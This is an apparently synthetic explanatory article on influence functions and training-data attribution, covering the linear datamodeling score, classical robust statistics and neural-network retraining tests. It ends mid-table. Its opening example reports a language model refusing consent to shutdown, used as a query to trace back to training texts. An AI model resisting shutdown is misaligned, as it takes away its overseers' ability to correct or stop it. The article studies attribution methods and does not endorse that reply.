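# Influence functions and empirical methods for tracing neural network behaviour to training data

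## What training-data attribution asks and how its answers are scored

Training-data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to something a machine learning model does. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, to explain a classifier's mistakes and to choose what to train on. With language models, they also use it to judge whether a striking output is a near-copy of training data or a sign of broader generalisation.

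Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give a good example of the kind of question involved. Their prompt told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The reply included the sentence "I do not consent to being shut down." Which training texts led the model to write that? (For the largest model they studied, the top-scoring text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew.)

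The question is too loosely worded to have a definite answer, since nothing in a finished model records which text did what. Researchers usually make it definite with a counterfactual, asking how much more or less likely the refusal would become if one text were removed from the training data and the model were trained again. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, instead describes adding one more copy of a text. For very small changes in a text's weight, adding and removing have equal and opposite effects, so the choice between them is a convention.

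### Terms and families of methods

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to fit a set of training examples, each of which is a stretch of text for a language model or a labelled picture for an image classifier. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

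Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The direction of each step comes from the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Curvature is how quickly those slopes change, and the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives that records it. Curvature matters because the same pull from one training example moves the parameters far in directions where curvature is low and hardly at all where it is high.

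The query is the output whose origins one wants to trace, together with a number that measures it, such as the log-probability of the refusal. Write *D* for the training data, *θ(D)* for the parameters that training on *D* produces, and *f* for the query's number. The leave-one-out effect of an example *z* is then

*f(θ(D without z)) − f(θ(D))*.

Measuring each training example's effect on a model directly requires one retraining per example, which is infeasible for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect by using gradients and curvature to calculate how the fitted model would change if an example had slightly more or less weight. Retraining methods train many models on different subsets of the data and infer each example's effect from the results. The best-known of these methods is datamodels, which fit a simple function to those results. Gradient similarity gives an example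 a high score when its gradient aligns with the query's, on the assumption that a training step that improved the model on the example would also have improved it on the query.

Text search does not use the model. The standard method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) includes it as a baseline to show how well a method can perform without access to any model.

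### The average model and this particular model

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed fixes both. Two runs on identical data with different seeds therefore give different models. This means the question "what would have happened without this text?" can be about either how a newly trained model would behave on average over seeds, or how this particular model would have turned out with the same seed and only that text missing.

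Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the second reading single-model attribution, and argue that it is often what people want to know. That seems right for the shutdown reply, which came from one particular model. They also show why the distinction matters for measuring accuracy. Let *f* be the output of a retrained model, which varies with the seed, let *E[f]* be its average, and let *p* be a method's prediction. The expected squared error splits in two:

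*E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]*.

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the variance due to training randomness. Suppose two equally likely seeds give outputs of 0.2 and 0.6, and a method predicts 0.5. The average output is 0.4, so the reducible part of the squared error is 0.01 and the random part is 0.04. A method that predicted this average would still have four-fifths of the original error. Fixing the seed makes the second term zero, so accuracy figures from fixed-seed and random-seed settings have different upper limits.

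Averaging perfect answers to the single-model question over many seeds gives the average-model answer, but the average can't be used to recover the answer for each model. Averages can also hide an example's effect on the variation between runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution and ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution. In a small curve-fitting problem, they found a data point that a score based on the mean would rank low, because removing it shifted the average prediction only modestly, even though it made predictions vary far more between runs.

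The effect of a single training example is usually small compared with the effect of the random seed, so measuring it takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a leave-one-out check on a small language model with 1,024 training sequences. Measuring the effects of 50 of those sequences, with 50 seeds to average out the noise, took 2,550 training runs.

Retraining is often impossible, because someone who downloads a finished model may have neither the training code nor the intermediate checkpoints. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that attribution should then measure how sensitive the model is to a training example rather than how much the example contributed to it. As their reference measurement, they train the finished model a little further, with and without the example, and compare the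 outputs. This shows how the finished model responds to the example, which may differ from the example's effect during the original training.

### The linear datamodeling score

Since single-example effects are so hard to measure, most evaluations remove many examples at once. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced to compare attribution methods. It works as follows:

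1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (half the data is a common choice).
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and record the average output for the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gave to the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and again by measured output, and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.
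5. Repeat for many queries and average.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a method gives six training texts, A to F, scores of 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −2 for the shutdown query. A positive score means that including the text makes the refusal more likely. Five models are each retrained on three of the texts.

| Texts in training | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured log-probability of refusal | Measured rank | Squared rank difference |
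|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F | 6 | 4 | −2.0 | 5 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 8 | 5 | −2.3 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, E | 5 | 3 | −2.9 | 3 | 0 |
| B, D, F | 2 | 2 | −3.6 | 1 | 1 |
| D, E, F | −1 | 1 | −3.4 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With *m* subsets and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by *m(m² − 1)*, so here it is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The bottom two models differ by only 0.2. If another seed had swapped them, the score would have been 0.9, even though the method was the same. Real evaluations therefore use far more models. For example, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 100 subsets and retrained on each one between 5 and 100 times.

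Even so, some noise remains. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate how much it lowers the score. Let *λ* be the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let *R* be the number of seeds per subset. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is then divided by √(1 + *λ/R*), and the rank correlation falls by a similar amount. They estimate *λ* at 3.43 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but only 0.19 for QNLI, a language-understanding task, and 0.39 for WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With the usual five seeds, a flawless method would score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.98 on QNLI. With one seed, it would score about 0.48 on CIFAR-10. A mediocre score on an image task may therefore be due as much to noise in the retrained models as to the method.

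Using few subsets causes a separate bias. The formula that Vary and colleagues apply gives an average score of about 0.70 on five subsets for a method with a true score of 0.80, if predictions and outputs are jointly normal. Both problems have known corrections, but uncorrected scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

### What the score leaves out

The LDS measures how well a method ranks the combined effects of many contributions, but it does not check the size of those effects. Multiplying every score in the toy case by a thousand leaves the LDS at 0.8. Adding 10 to every score also leaves it unchanged, because each subset has three texts and so every prediction rises by 30. But text F's score changes from −2 to +8, which indicates that the text encourages the refusal instead of discouraging it. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still give individual examples the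 wrong sign.

The test also rarely measures the effect of removing a whole group of similar texts, because a random half of a large corpus keeps roughly half of any such group. Someone who wants to explain the shutdown reply will probably read only the ten or twenty top-ranked texts. Bae and colleagues therefore add a more targeted test in which they remove the examples that a method ranks highest for a correctly classified item, retrain the model, and check whether the classification flips.

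Adding up scores also assumes that each example's effect is independent of the others. If two texts state the same fact, the model may still learn it when either one is removed, but not when both are. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that summing individual scores can discard such joint effects, even when the underlying model of the data has captured them.

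The LDS also does not test for relevance, although a reader shown a list of influential texts expects to see some connection with the query. Cherian, in *Data Attribution*, separates predictive attribution, which concerns what would happen under different data, from corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports a statement, as a citation does. (A third, game-theoretic sense concerns the fair division of credit.) A method designed for predictive attribution can do badly at corroborative attribution. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained language models on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. BM25 found those documents well, but most of the gradient methods they tried recovered few.

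Park and colleagues point out that the visual similarity of two images only partly indicates how much one affects the way the model handles the other, so judging by eye can't replace retraining. A large effect on the model also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Under the Influence* that a text may score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the property of interest. They test for this by training models with and without the texts that carry the property.

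### Theory, comparability and cost

Whether the empirical methods alone would have given comparable attribution with less compute depends on what counts as theory. Here, theory means a derivation that starts from the counterfactual, assumes that training has reached a well-behaved minimum of the loss, and arrives at a formula that multiplies the inverse Hessian by the query's gradient on one side and the training example's gradient on the other. An empirical method uses retrained models or similarity and doesn't invert a curvature matrix.

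The boundary between influence functions and gradient similarity is blurry. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, turns the influence formula into gradient similarity. Wei and colleagues derive both from the same approximation to further training, keeping the curvature term for influence functions and dropping it for gradient similarity.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues proposed alongside the LDS, is in between, with one step taken from theory and the others justified mainly by results. It treats the network as if it were linear in its parameters, applies a leave-one-out formula from classical statistics, and compresses the gradients by random projection to save memory. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these three steps for models with fewer parameters than training examples. In that setting, the leave-one-out formula adds negligible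 error. The linear approximation adds a lot, but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, and the projection can add significantly more.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes the target of attribution from the approximation used to estimate it. Theory might supply either. Two methods are comparable only if they have the same target: the same model and query, the same share of data removed, and the same interpretation of the counterfactual (average or single-model). Under those conditions, a similar LDS is good evidence that they predict the effects of random removals equally well. It is weaker evidence that their top-ranked texts are equally influential or relevant, which requires separate tests.

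The compute needed for attribution depends on the method and the number of queries. Ilyas and Engstrom's method differentiates through the whole training run, which takes three to five times as much compute as training and must be repeated for each query. TRAK and EK-FAC, the influence-function method that Grosse and colleagues used, do most of their computation once, so further queries take little compute. Access also limits the choice of method, since one that needs retraining or saved checkpoints is of no use to someone who has only the finished model.

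Checking a method also costs money, because the usual tests require retraining the model hundreds or even thousands of times, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). A derivation could in principle save some of that expense by guaranteeing accuracy in advance, but only where its assumptions hold. Neural networks usually violate those assumptions, so influence functions need the same retraining tests as empirical methods.

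## The classical theory of influence, from Hampel to deleted observations

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points can't ruin. Frank Hampel introduced them in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, under the name "influence curve". Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, applied the idea to a range of old and new estimators, including trimmed means and maximum-likelihood estimates.

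### The influence curve

An estimator is normally a rule for turning a list of observations into a number. Hampel treated it instead as a function *T* of a whole probability distribution *F*. "The mean" then applies equally to a population and to a sample in which each of *n* observations has probability 1/*n*. Now move a small share *ε* of the probability to a single point *x*. The influence curve is the rate at which the estimate changes as that share shrinks to zero:

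*IC(x) = lim (ε → 0) of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε*,

where *δₓ* is the distribution with all its probability at *x*.

If *F* has mean *μ*, the contaminated distribution has mean *(1 − ε)μ + εx*, so the influence curve of the mean is *x − μ*. This is unbounded, so a single extreme observation can move the mean arbitrarily far. The influence curve of the median *m* is +1/(2*f(m)*) for points above the median and −1/(2*f(m)*) for points below it, where *f(m)* is the probability density at the median. A point far above the median therefore moves it as much as a point slightly above it.

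Robust statisticians wanted estimators with bounded influence curves, so that no single observation could dominate the result. One example is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest few per cent of observations before averaging. Training-data attribution uses the same derivative to find the dominant observations rather than guard against them.

### Deleting one observation

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose mean is 4. Deleting the 10 leaves a mean of 2.5, a change of −1.5. The influence curve at 10 has the value 10 − 4 = 6, and the 10 makes up one-fifth of the data, so the influence estimate of the change is −6/5 = −1.2. (The median moves from 3 to 2.5, and would do so even if the largest number were 1,000.)

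The estimate is too small because it extends the tangent line at full weight all the way to deletion. If the 10 has weight *w* and the other numbers have weight 1, the mean is (10 + 10*w*)/(4 + *w*), and its slope in *w* is 30/(4 + *w*)². The slope rises from 1.2 at *w* = 1 to 1.875 at *w* = 0. Its average over that range is 1.5, the true effect. For the mean of *n* observations, the true change is always *n/(n − 1)* times the estimate. Here that is 5/4 × 1.2 = 1.5. With 500 observations, the correction is only 0.2%.

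Jaeckel (1972) moved from a theoretical distribution to weights on actual observations in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum. The ordinary jackknife estimates how much a statistic would vary from one sample to another by deleting each observation in turn, recomputing the statistic and measuring the spread of the results. Jaeckel gave each observation slightly less weight instead of deleting it, and took the limit as the reduction went to zero. This yields Hampel's curve with the observed sample in place of the unknown distribution.

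For the five numbers above, the ordinary jackknife estimates the variance of the mean as 2.5 and the infinitesimal jackknife as 2.0, again a ratio of 5/4. Jaeckel proved that, under smoothness conditions, both estimates approach the correct variance in large samples. He expected the choice between them to depend on which was easier to compute.

### The formula for a fitted model

Jaeckel also worked out how an observation's weight affects an estimate that solves an equation, such as the one that sets the slope of a loss to zero. With one parameter, the effect is minus the slope of that observation's loss, divided by the sum of the second derivatives over all observations. With many parameters, multiplying by the inverse Hessian replaces the division.

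*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the method to deep learning, gives a standard derivation. Let *R(θ)* be the average training loss over *n* examples, *L(z, θ)* the loss on example *z*, and *θ̂* the parameters that minimise *R*.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so *∇R(θ̂)* = 0.
2. Add a small extra weight *ε* to example *z*. The new minimum *θ(ε)* satisfies *∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε))* = 0.
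3. Differentiate this equation with respect to *ε* and set *ε* to zero. Writing *H* for the Hessian of *R* at *θ̂*, the result is *H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂)* = 0.
4. Solve for the derivative:

*dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)*.

Deleting *z* corresponds to *ε* = −1/*n*, so it changes the parameters by roughly *(1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)*. By the chain rule, it changes the query's number *f* by roughly

*(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)*.

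The mean is a special case because it minimises the average of ½(*x* − *θ*)², which has a Hessian of 1. The gradient at the observation 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and dividing by 5 gives −1.2, as before.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the rest of the data limits a change in the parameters, since curvature is high in directions where such a change would raise the loss on many examples. Koh and Liang showed its effect in a small model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore overlap. When they included it, many training 7s turned out to be harmful, so in this model curvature changed the sign of many scores as well as their size.

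The derivation, and its use to predict deletions, require several assumptions:

- Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so the gradient there is zero.
- The loss has second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and the query's number has first derivatives.
- The Hessian is invertible. Koh and Liang assume strict convexity with a positive definite Hessian, which means that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point and upward curvature in every direction.
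- Retraining on the altered data leads to the minimum that the old one shifts into, rather than to a different one. Strict convexity ensures this, because there is only one minimum and neither the random seed nor the order of the data affects it.
- Everything else in the training objective stays the same, including the other examples and any regularisation (a penalty on large parameters).
- Deletion is a small enough change that a straight line describes its effect on both the parameters and the query.
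- If the aim is to predict the removal of a group by adding up scores, the examples in the group don't interact.

Neural networks break several of these assumptions at once, but breaking just one can spoil the estimates. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist. The formula greatly overestimated the effects of deletion. When they calculated influence from a slightly smoothed version of the loss, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the results of retraining on the original loss.

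### Leverage and Cook's distance

In linear regression the effect of a deletion has an exact formula, so it is possible to see precisely what the influence estimate misses. Let *xᵢ* be the list of features of example *i*, *yᵢ* the value to predict, *X* the table whose rows are the *xᵢ*, and *β̂* the least-squares coefficients. The residual *eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ̂* is the error on example *i*. The leverage of the example is

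*hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ*,

a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at *xᵢ* follows *yᵢ*. Examples with unusual features have high leverage. Deleting example *i* changes the coefficients by exactly

*−(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)*.

The influence formula gives the same expression without the division by 1 − *hᵢ*, because it uses the Hessian of the full data set, which includes the curvature contributed by the deleted example. Deleting the example removes that curvature, so the parameters move further than the formula predicts. For a simple mean, every observation has leverage 1/*n*, so dividing by 1 − *hᵢ* multiplies the estimate by *n*/(*n* − 1), the correction factor from the earlier example.

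Dropping the factor has little effect when all the leverages are small. If they are large but equal, the estimates are too small but the order of the examples is still right, so a rank-based test such as the linear datamodeling score would not detect the error. If the leverages differ, the order can also be wrong. The following invented example fits a line through the origin, *y = βx*, to five points. The best slope is 1.2.

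| Point (*x*, *y*) | Leverage | Residual | Influence estimate of change in slope | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 0.05 | −3.2 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| (1, 2) | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (1, 2) | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| (1, 6) | 0.05 | 4.8 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| (4, 4) | 0.80 | −0.8 | +0.16 | +0.80 |

The influence estimate ranks (1, 6) highest and gives (4, 4) the same score as (1, −2), although the actual influence of (4, 4) is more than three times that of any other point. The estimate for (4, 4) is too low because the point pulls the fitted line close to itself, which makes its residual small.

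In the extreme case where only one example has a certain feature, the regression fits that example perfectly, with a leverage of 1 and a residual of 0. The example's influence estimate is therefore zero, even though the data would not determine the feature's coefficient without it.

Jaeckel's memorandum gives an expression, without a leverage factor, for the influence of each observation on a regression slope. Jaeckel's condition for the resulting variance estimate is that no small group of observations should account for too much of the spread in the explanatory variable, which amounts to ruling out high leverage.

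Statisticians who wanted to find influential observations couldn't rule it out, since the high-leverage cases were among the ones they were looking for. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how far a deletion moves the whole set of coefficients, relative to their statistical uncertainty. Cook's distance, as statisticians now call it, is

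*Dᵢ = (rᵢ² / p) · hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)*,

where *p* is the number of coefficients and *rᵢ* is the residual divided by its estimated standard deviation. An observation scores highly if the model fits it badly, if it has high leverage, or both. In the table's example, (4, 4) has a Cook's distance of about 1.45 and (1, 6) has one of about 0.15, so the order now agrees with the actual changes.

Cook and Sanford Weisberg went on to study influence functions in regression in a 1980 paper, using a data set of 24 observations and a model with 10 parameters. With data that small, exact answers were feasible to compute, and much of the early literature either computed them or described the size of the error. Koh and Liang cite Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, for the inverse-Hessian formula.

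### Guarantees for convex problems

Koh and Liang call their derivation "not fully rigorous", since it drops the higher-order terms without bounding them. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues provide a bound in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018). They require a smooth loss and a Hessian whose inverse exists and is bounded over the whole permitted range of parameters. For a model that minimises a loss, the Hessian condition amounts to strong convexity. They also require that the Hessian change at a limited rate near the fitted parameters, and that the average squared sizes of the gradients and Hessians be bounded.

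Limiting only averages improves on many earlier proofs, which needed a limit on every gradient. Even the mean of normally distributed data fails that stricter condition, because the largest deviation grows with the sample size.

Under these conditions, the distance between the estimated and the refitted parameters is at most

*2 C² K δ²*.

Here *C* limits the size of the inverse Hessian, *K* is a constant that depends on the number of parameters and on how fast the Hessian changes, and *δ* measures how much the reweighting can alter the average gradient and Hessian. Because *δ* is squared, the error shrinks faster than the effect. If the individual gradients are also bounded, the effect of deleting a fixed number of examples shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and the error in proportion to 1/*n*². If only the averages are bounded, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The mean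 follows the 1/*n*² pattern. For an observation 6 units above the mean, the true change and the estimate differ by 6/(*n*(*n* − 1)), which is 0.3 for five observations and 0.000024 for 500.

Someone with a convex model and far more examples than parameters can invert one matrix, then estimate the effect of any small deletion with a single matrix-vector multiplication instead of refitting the model. Giordano and colleagues note that the inversion is most of the computation, and that their method can be ten times faster than repeated refitting.

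The bound is much less informative when there are many parameters, since all its constants may grow with their number. One remedy is to add further terms of the Taylor series. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, give an algorithm for this and analyse its error, though without numerical experiments. But with these terms, the estimated effect of deleting a group is no longer the sum of the estimated effects of deleting its members, so one can't find the most influential group by picking the observations with the highest individual scores.

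Another remedy is a Newton step, which approximates the loss by a quadratic (a parabola in one dimension, a bowl in more) with the same slope and curvature at the current parameters, and jumps to its lowest point. To estimate the effect of deleting an example, one applies the step to the loss on the remaining data, so the Hessian excludes the deleted example. The least-squares loss is exactly quadratic, so the Newton step gives the exact deletion formula, including the leverage factor.

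Kamiar Rahnama Rad and Arian Maleki applied this idea to cross-validation, which tests a model on observations left out of its training. In *A Scalable Estimate of the Extra-Sample Prediction Error via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2018), they take one Newton step for each omitted observation in a regularised regression. They prove that the resulting error estimate approaches the true leave-one-out value as the data grow, even when there are as many features as observations. Their guarantee concerns the average error on omitted observations, which is easier to estimate than the effect of one example on one chosen query.

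### Restoring the leverage factor in high dimensions

In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With one parameter per hundred examples, the leverage correction to an influence estimate is typically about 1%. With one parameter for every two examples, the actual effect of deleting an example is typically about twice the influence estimate. Classical statisticians could therefore often ignore the correction, but omitting it causes serious errors in models with many parameters.

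Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) restore the factor in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. They compute the Newton step for deleting each example alone, then add up the steps of a group's members to predict the effect of removing the group. For a large class of models that includes logistic regression, this means multiplying each example's influence by 1/(1 − *hᵢ*). In logistic regression the leverage is *hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the model's predicted probability and *H* is the sum of the examples' Hessians rather than their average. Each correction takes only one extra matrix-vector product, and the scores remain additive.

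They tested this by refitting logistic regressions on five tasks, such as telling dogs from fish and spam from ordinary email, with 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. They removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training data, some chosen at random and some made up of similar examples. Plain influence typically underestimated the effects on test predictions and losses. The rescaled version came close to the refitted results in almost every case, but was less accurate on a sound classification task.

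Two further checks support leverage as the explanation. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed reviews from a set of film reviews while keeping 512 features, and plain influence got worse as the number of reviews approached 512. When they strengthened the regularisation on the dog-and-fish task, the two methods' estimates converged, because a strong penalty supplies most of the curvature and deleting an example then hardly changes the Hessian.

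These results also explain why, in earlier work on groups of examples, influence estimates were usually too small but often in the right order. If most examples have a similar factor, leaving it out shrinks every prediction by about the same proportion. On a task of classifying cats and dogs, however, the factors evidently differed between groups chosen in different ways, and plain influence put the groups in the wrong order, while the rescaled scores remained accurate.

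The omission can also hide bad data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test photograph to the training set, for example a car labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for the same photograph. Plain influence tended to understate the change, as it did for the point (4, 4) in the table. The rescaled estimates were much closer, though Rubinstein and Hopkins don't regard the method as a general defence against deliberate tampering.

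Their theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and a Newton step for the whole group, not the gap between the estimate and retraining. The two gaps are equal for least squares, but for logistic regression the claim that a Newton step is close to retraining relies on earlier theory and experiments.

In an informal calculation for least squares on random data with *n* examples and *d* parameters, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the rescaled estimate stays accurate as long as the number of deleted examples is well below *n*/√*d*. The bound of Giordano and colleagues for plain influence covers only about *n*/*d*² deletions in the same setting. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is 1,000 deletions for the rescaled estimate and one for plain influence. These are limits on what the proofs guarantee, and plain influence may well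 be accurate beyond its own limit.

The theorem also assumes that different examples pull the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, which is plausible for random data with many features but false for duplicates. Suppose the data in the table contained the point (4, 4) twice. Deleting one copy would change the slope by only 0.09, because the other copy would keep the line close to where it was. The rescaled method predicts the effect of each single deletion exactly and adds the two effects to predict a change of 0.18 for the pair, but deleting both copies changes the slope by 0.89.

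## Retraining tests of influence functions in neural networks, 2017 to 2022

When Koh and Liang applied the influence formula to neural networks in 2017, they faced two problems. A network has far too many parameters for anyone to invert its Hessian, and its training rarely ends at the single minimum that the derivation assumes. Methods borrowed from optimisation worked around the first problem. The second was harder to deal with, and most of the experiments over the next five years were attempts to measure how much it mattered.

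### Computing influence without forming the Hessian

Building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of *np² + p³* operations for *n* training examples and *p* parameters. With a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries. But the influence formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, which Koh and Liang computed without building or inverting the Hessian.

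They started from the product of the ordinary Hessian *H* with a vector *v*, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction *v*. Software can compute this product for one example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Two procedures use these products to obtain *H⁻¹v*.

Conjugate gradients replaces the inversion with a search for the vector *t* that minimises *½tᵀHt − vᵀt*, which is *H⁻¹v*. An exact answer takes *p* steps, though far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through the whole training set, which is slow when the set is large.

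LiSSA (the linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm) uses only one random example per step. Naman Agarwal, Brian Bullins and Elad Hazan devised it as a way to train models, in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016). Koh and Liang's version starts with *s₀ = v* and repeats

*sⱼ = v + (I − Hⱼ)sⱼ₋₁*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *Hⱼ* is the Hessian of the loss on one random example. If the curvature lies between 0 and 1 in every direction, the result approaches *H⁻¹v* on average. (Scaling the loss down keeps the curvature below 1.) With one parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and *v* = 1, the values run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 1/0.5 = 2. Nearly flat directions take much longer. At a curvature of 0.0001, 5,000 steps reach only about 39% of the right value, so stopping early understates influence along those directions.

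Choosing the right order of multiplication saves the most computation. Because *H* is symmetric, one can compute *∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L* from either end. Starting with the query gives a single vector, *H⁻¹∇f*, whose dot product with each training example's gradient is that example's influence. Each query therefore needs only one computationally intensive solve, however many training examples there are.

### Koh and Liang's own tests

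The first test used a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Koh and Liang picked a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes. LiSSA was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than the number of training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

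This model satisfies the theory's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that the approximate solvers work. Koh and Liang's other test used a convolutional network, a type of image classifier that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The network had only 2,616 parameters, and they trained it on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. It still hadn't converged, since another 500,000 steps lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian also wasn't positive definite.

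They therefore added a damping term of 0.01 to the Hessian's diagonal, which raises the curvature in every direction by 0.01. Damping turns slightly negative curvature positive and limits how far the estimate can move the parameters in flat directions. With damping *λ*, the inverse of a curvature *h* becomes 1/(*h* + *λ*). For *λ* = 0.01, the inverse falls only from 1 to about 0.99 at a curvature of 1, but from 10,000 to about 99 at a curvature of 0.0001.

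Each of the 100 most influential images was removed separately, and training continued from the existing weights for 30,000 steps each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

Influence functions can more easily predict the effect of removing an example when training continues from the existing model than when it restarts from scratch. The influence formula describes how the current minimum shifts when an example is given less weight, and a model that starts at or near that minimum will probably stay close to it. A network that starts again from random weights may settle in a different minimum for reasons unrelated to the removed example.

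If the model hasn't converged, some of the change measured after continued training comes from the extra steps rather than from deleting the example. Koh and Liang argue, based on a single Newton step, that this part is about the same whichever example one removes. If so, it shifts all the measured changes by a similar amount and barely affects their correlation with the predictions.

The choice of examples also made the test easier. The top 100 have the largest predicted effects, which should be the easiest to distinguish from noise, and good agreement among them may not extend to the other 5,400.

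Koh and Liang's evidence that curvature is worth computing comes from their logistic regression on images of 1s and 7s. When they omitted the inverse Hessian, which accounts for curvature, many images' influence scores had the wrong sign. Omitting the factor that gives badly fitted examples more weight produced large scores for many images with almost no influence. Without either component, the score is a scaled measure of pixel overlap, and it tracked influence poorly. They didn't report this comparison for their convolutional network, which left open whether curvature improves the estimates in a model that violates the theory's assumptions.

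Most of their applications also involved convex training problems. In one, they used influence to choose imperceptible changes to training images, then retrained only the top layer of a large image classifier. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to flip the prediction. Retraining confirmed that the formula finds powerful changes, but training only the top layer is equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features, a convex problem.

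### Depth, width and regularisation

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of test on a range of networks. They began with Iris, a data set of flower measurements, and used networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so that solver error couldn't explain a failure. They measured the true effect of removing an example by training for 7,500 more steps without it.

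For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated effects and effects measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a common form of regularisation. Without weight decay it was 0.51, and the Hessian was singular, so damping was needed. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates also became considerably less accurate as the number of layers increased, while the largest curvature in the Hessian rose.

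They then reproduced Koh and Liang's good result on a small convolutional network, but found that it depended on which training and test images they used. Correlations were much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of influence than for the top-ranked ones. Even for the top-ranked images, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image.

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the 40 top-ranked training images for a test image and removed each one in turn, continuing training without it for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows some of the resulting rank correlations. LeNet, VGG and ResNet are standard image classifiers, listed roughly from shallowest to deepest. All columns except the last are for training with weight decay.

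| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
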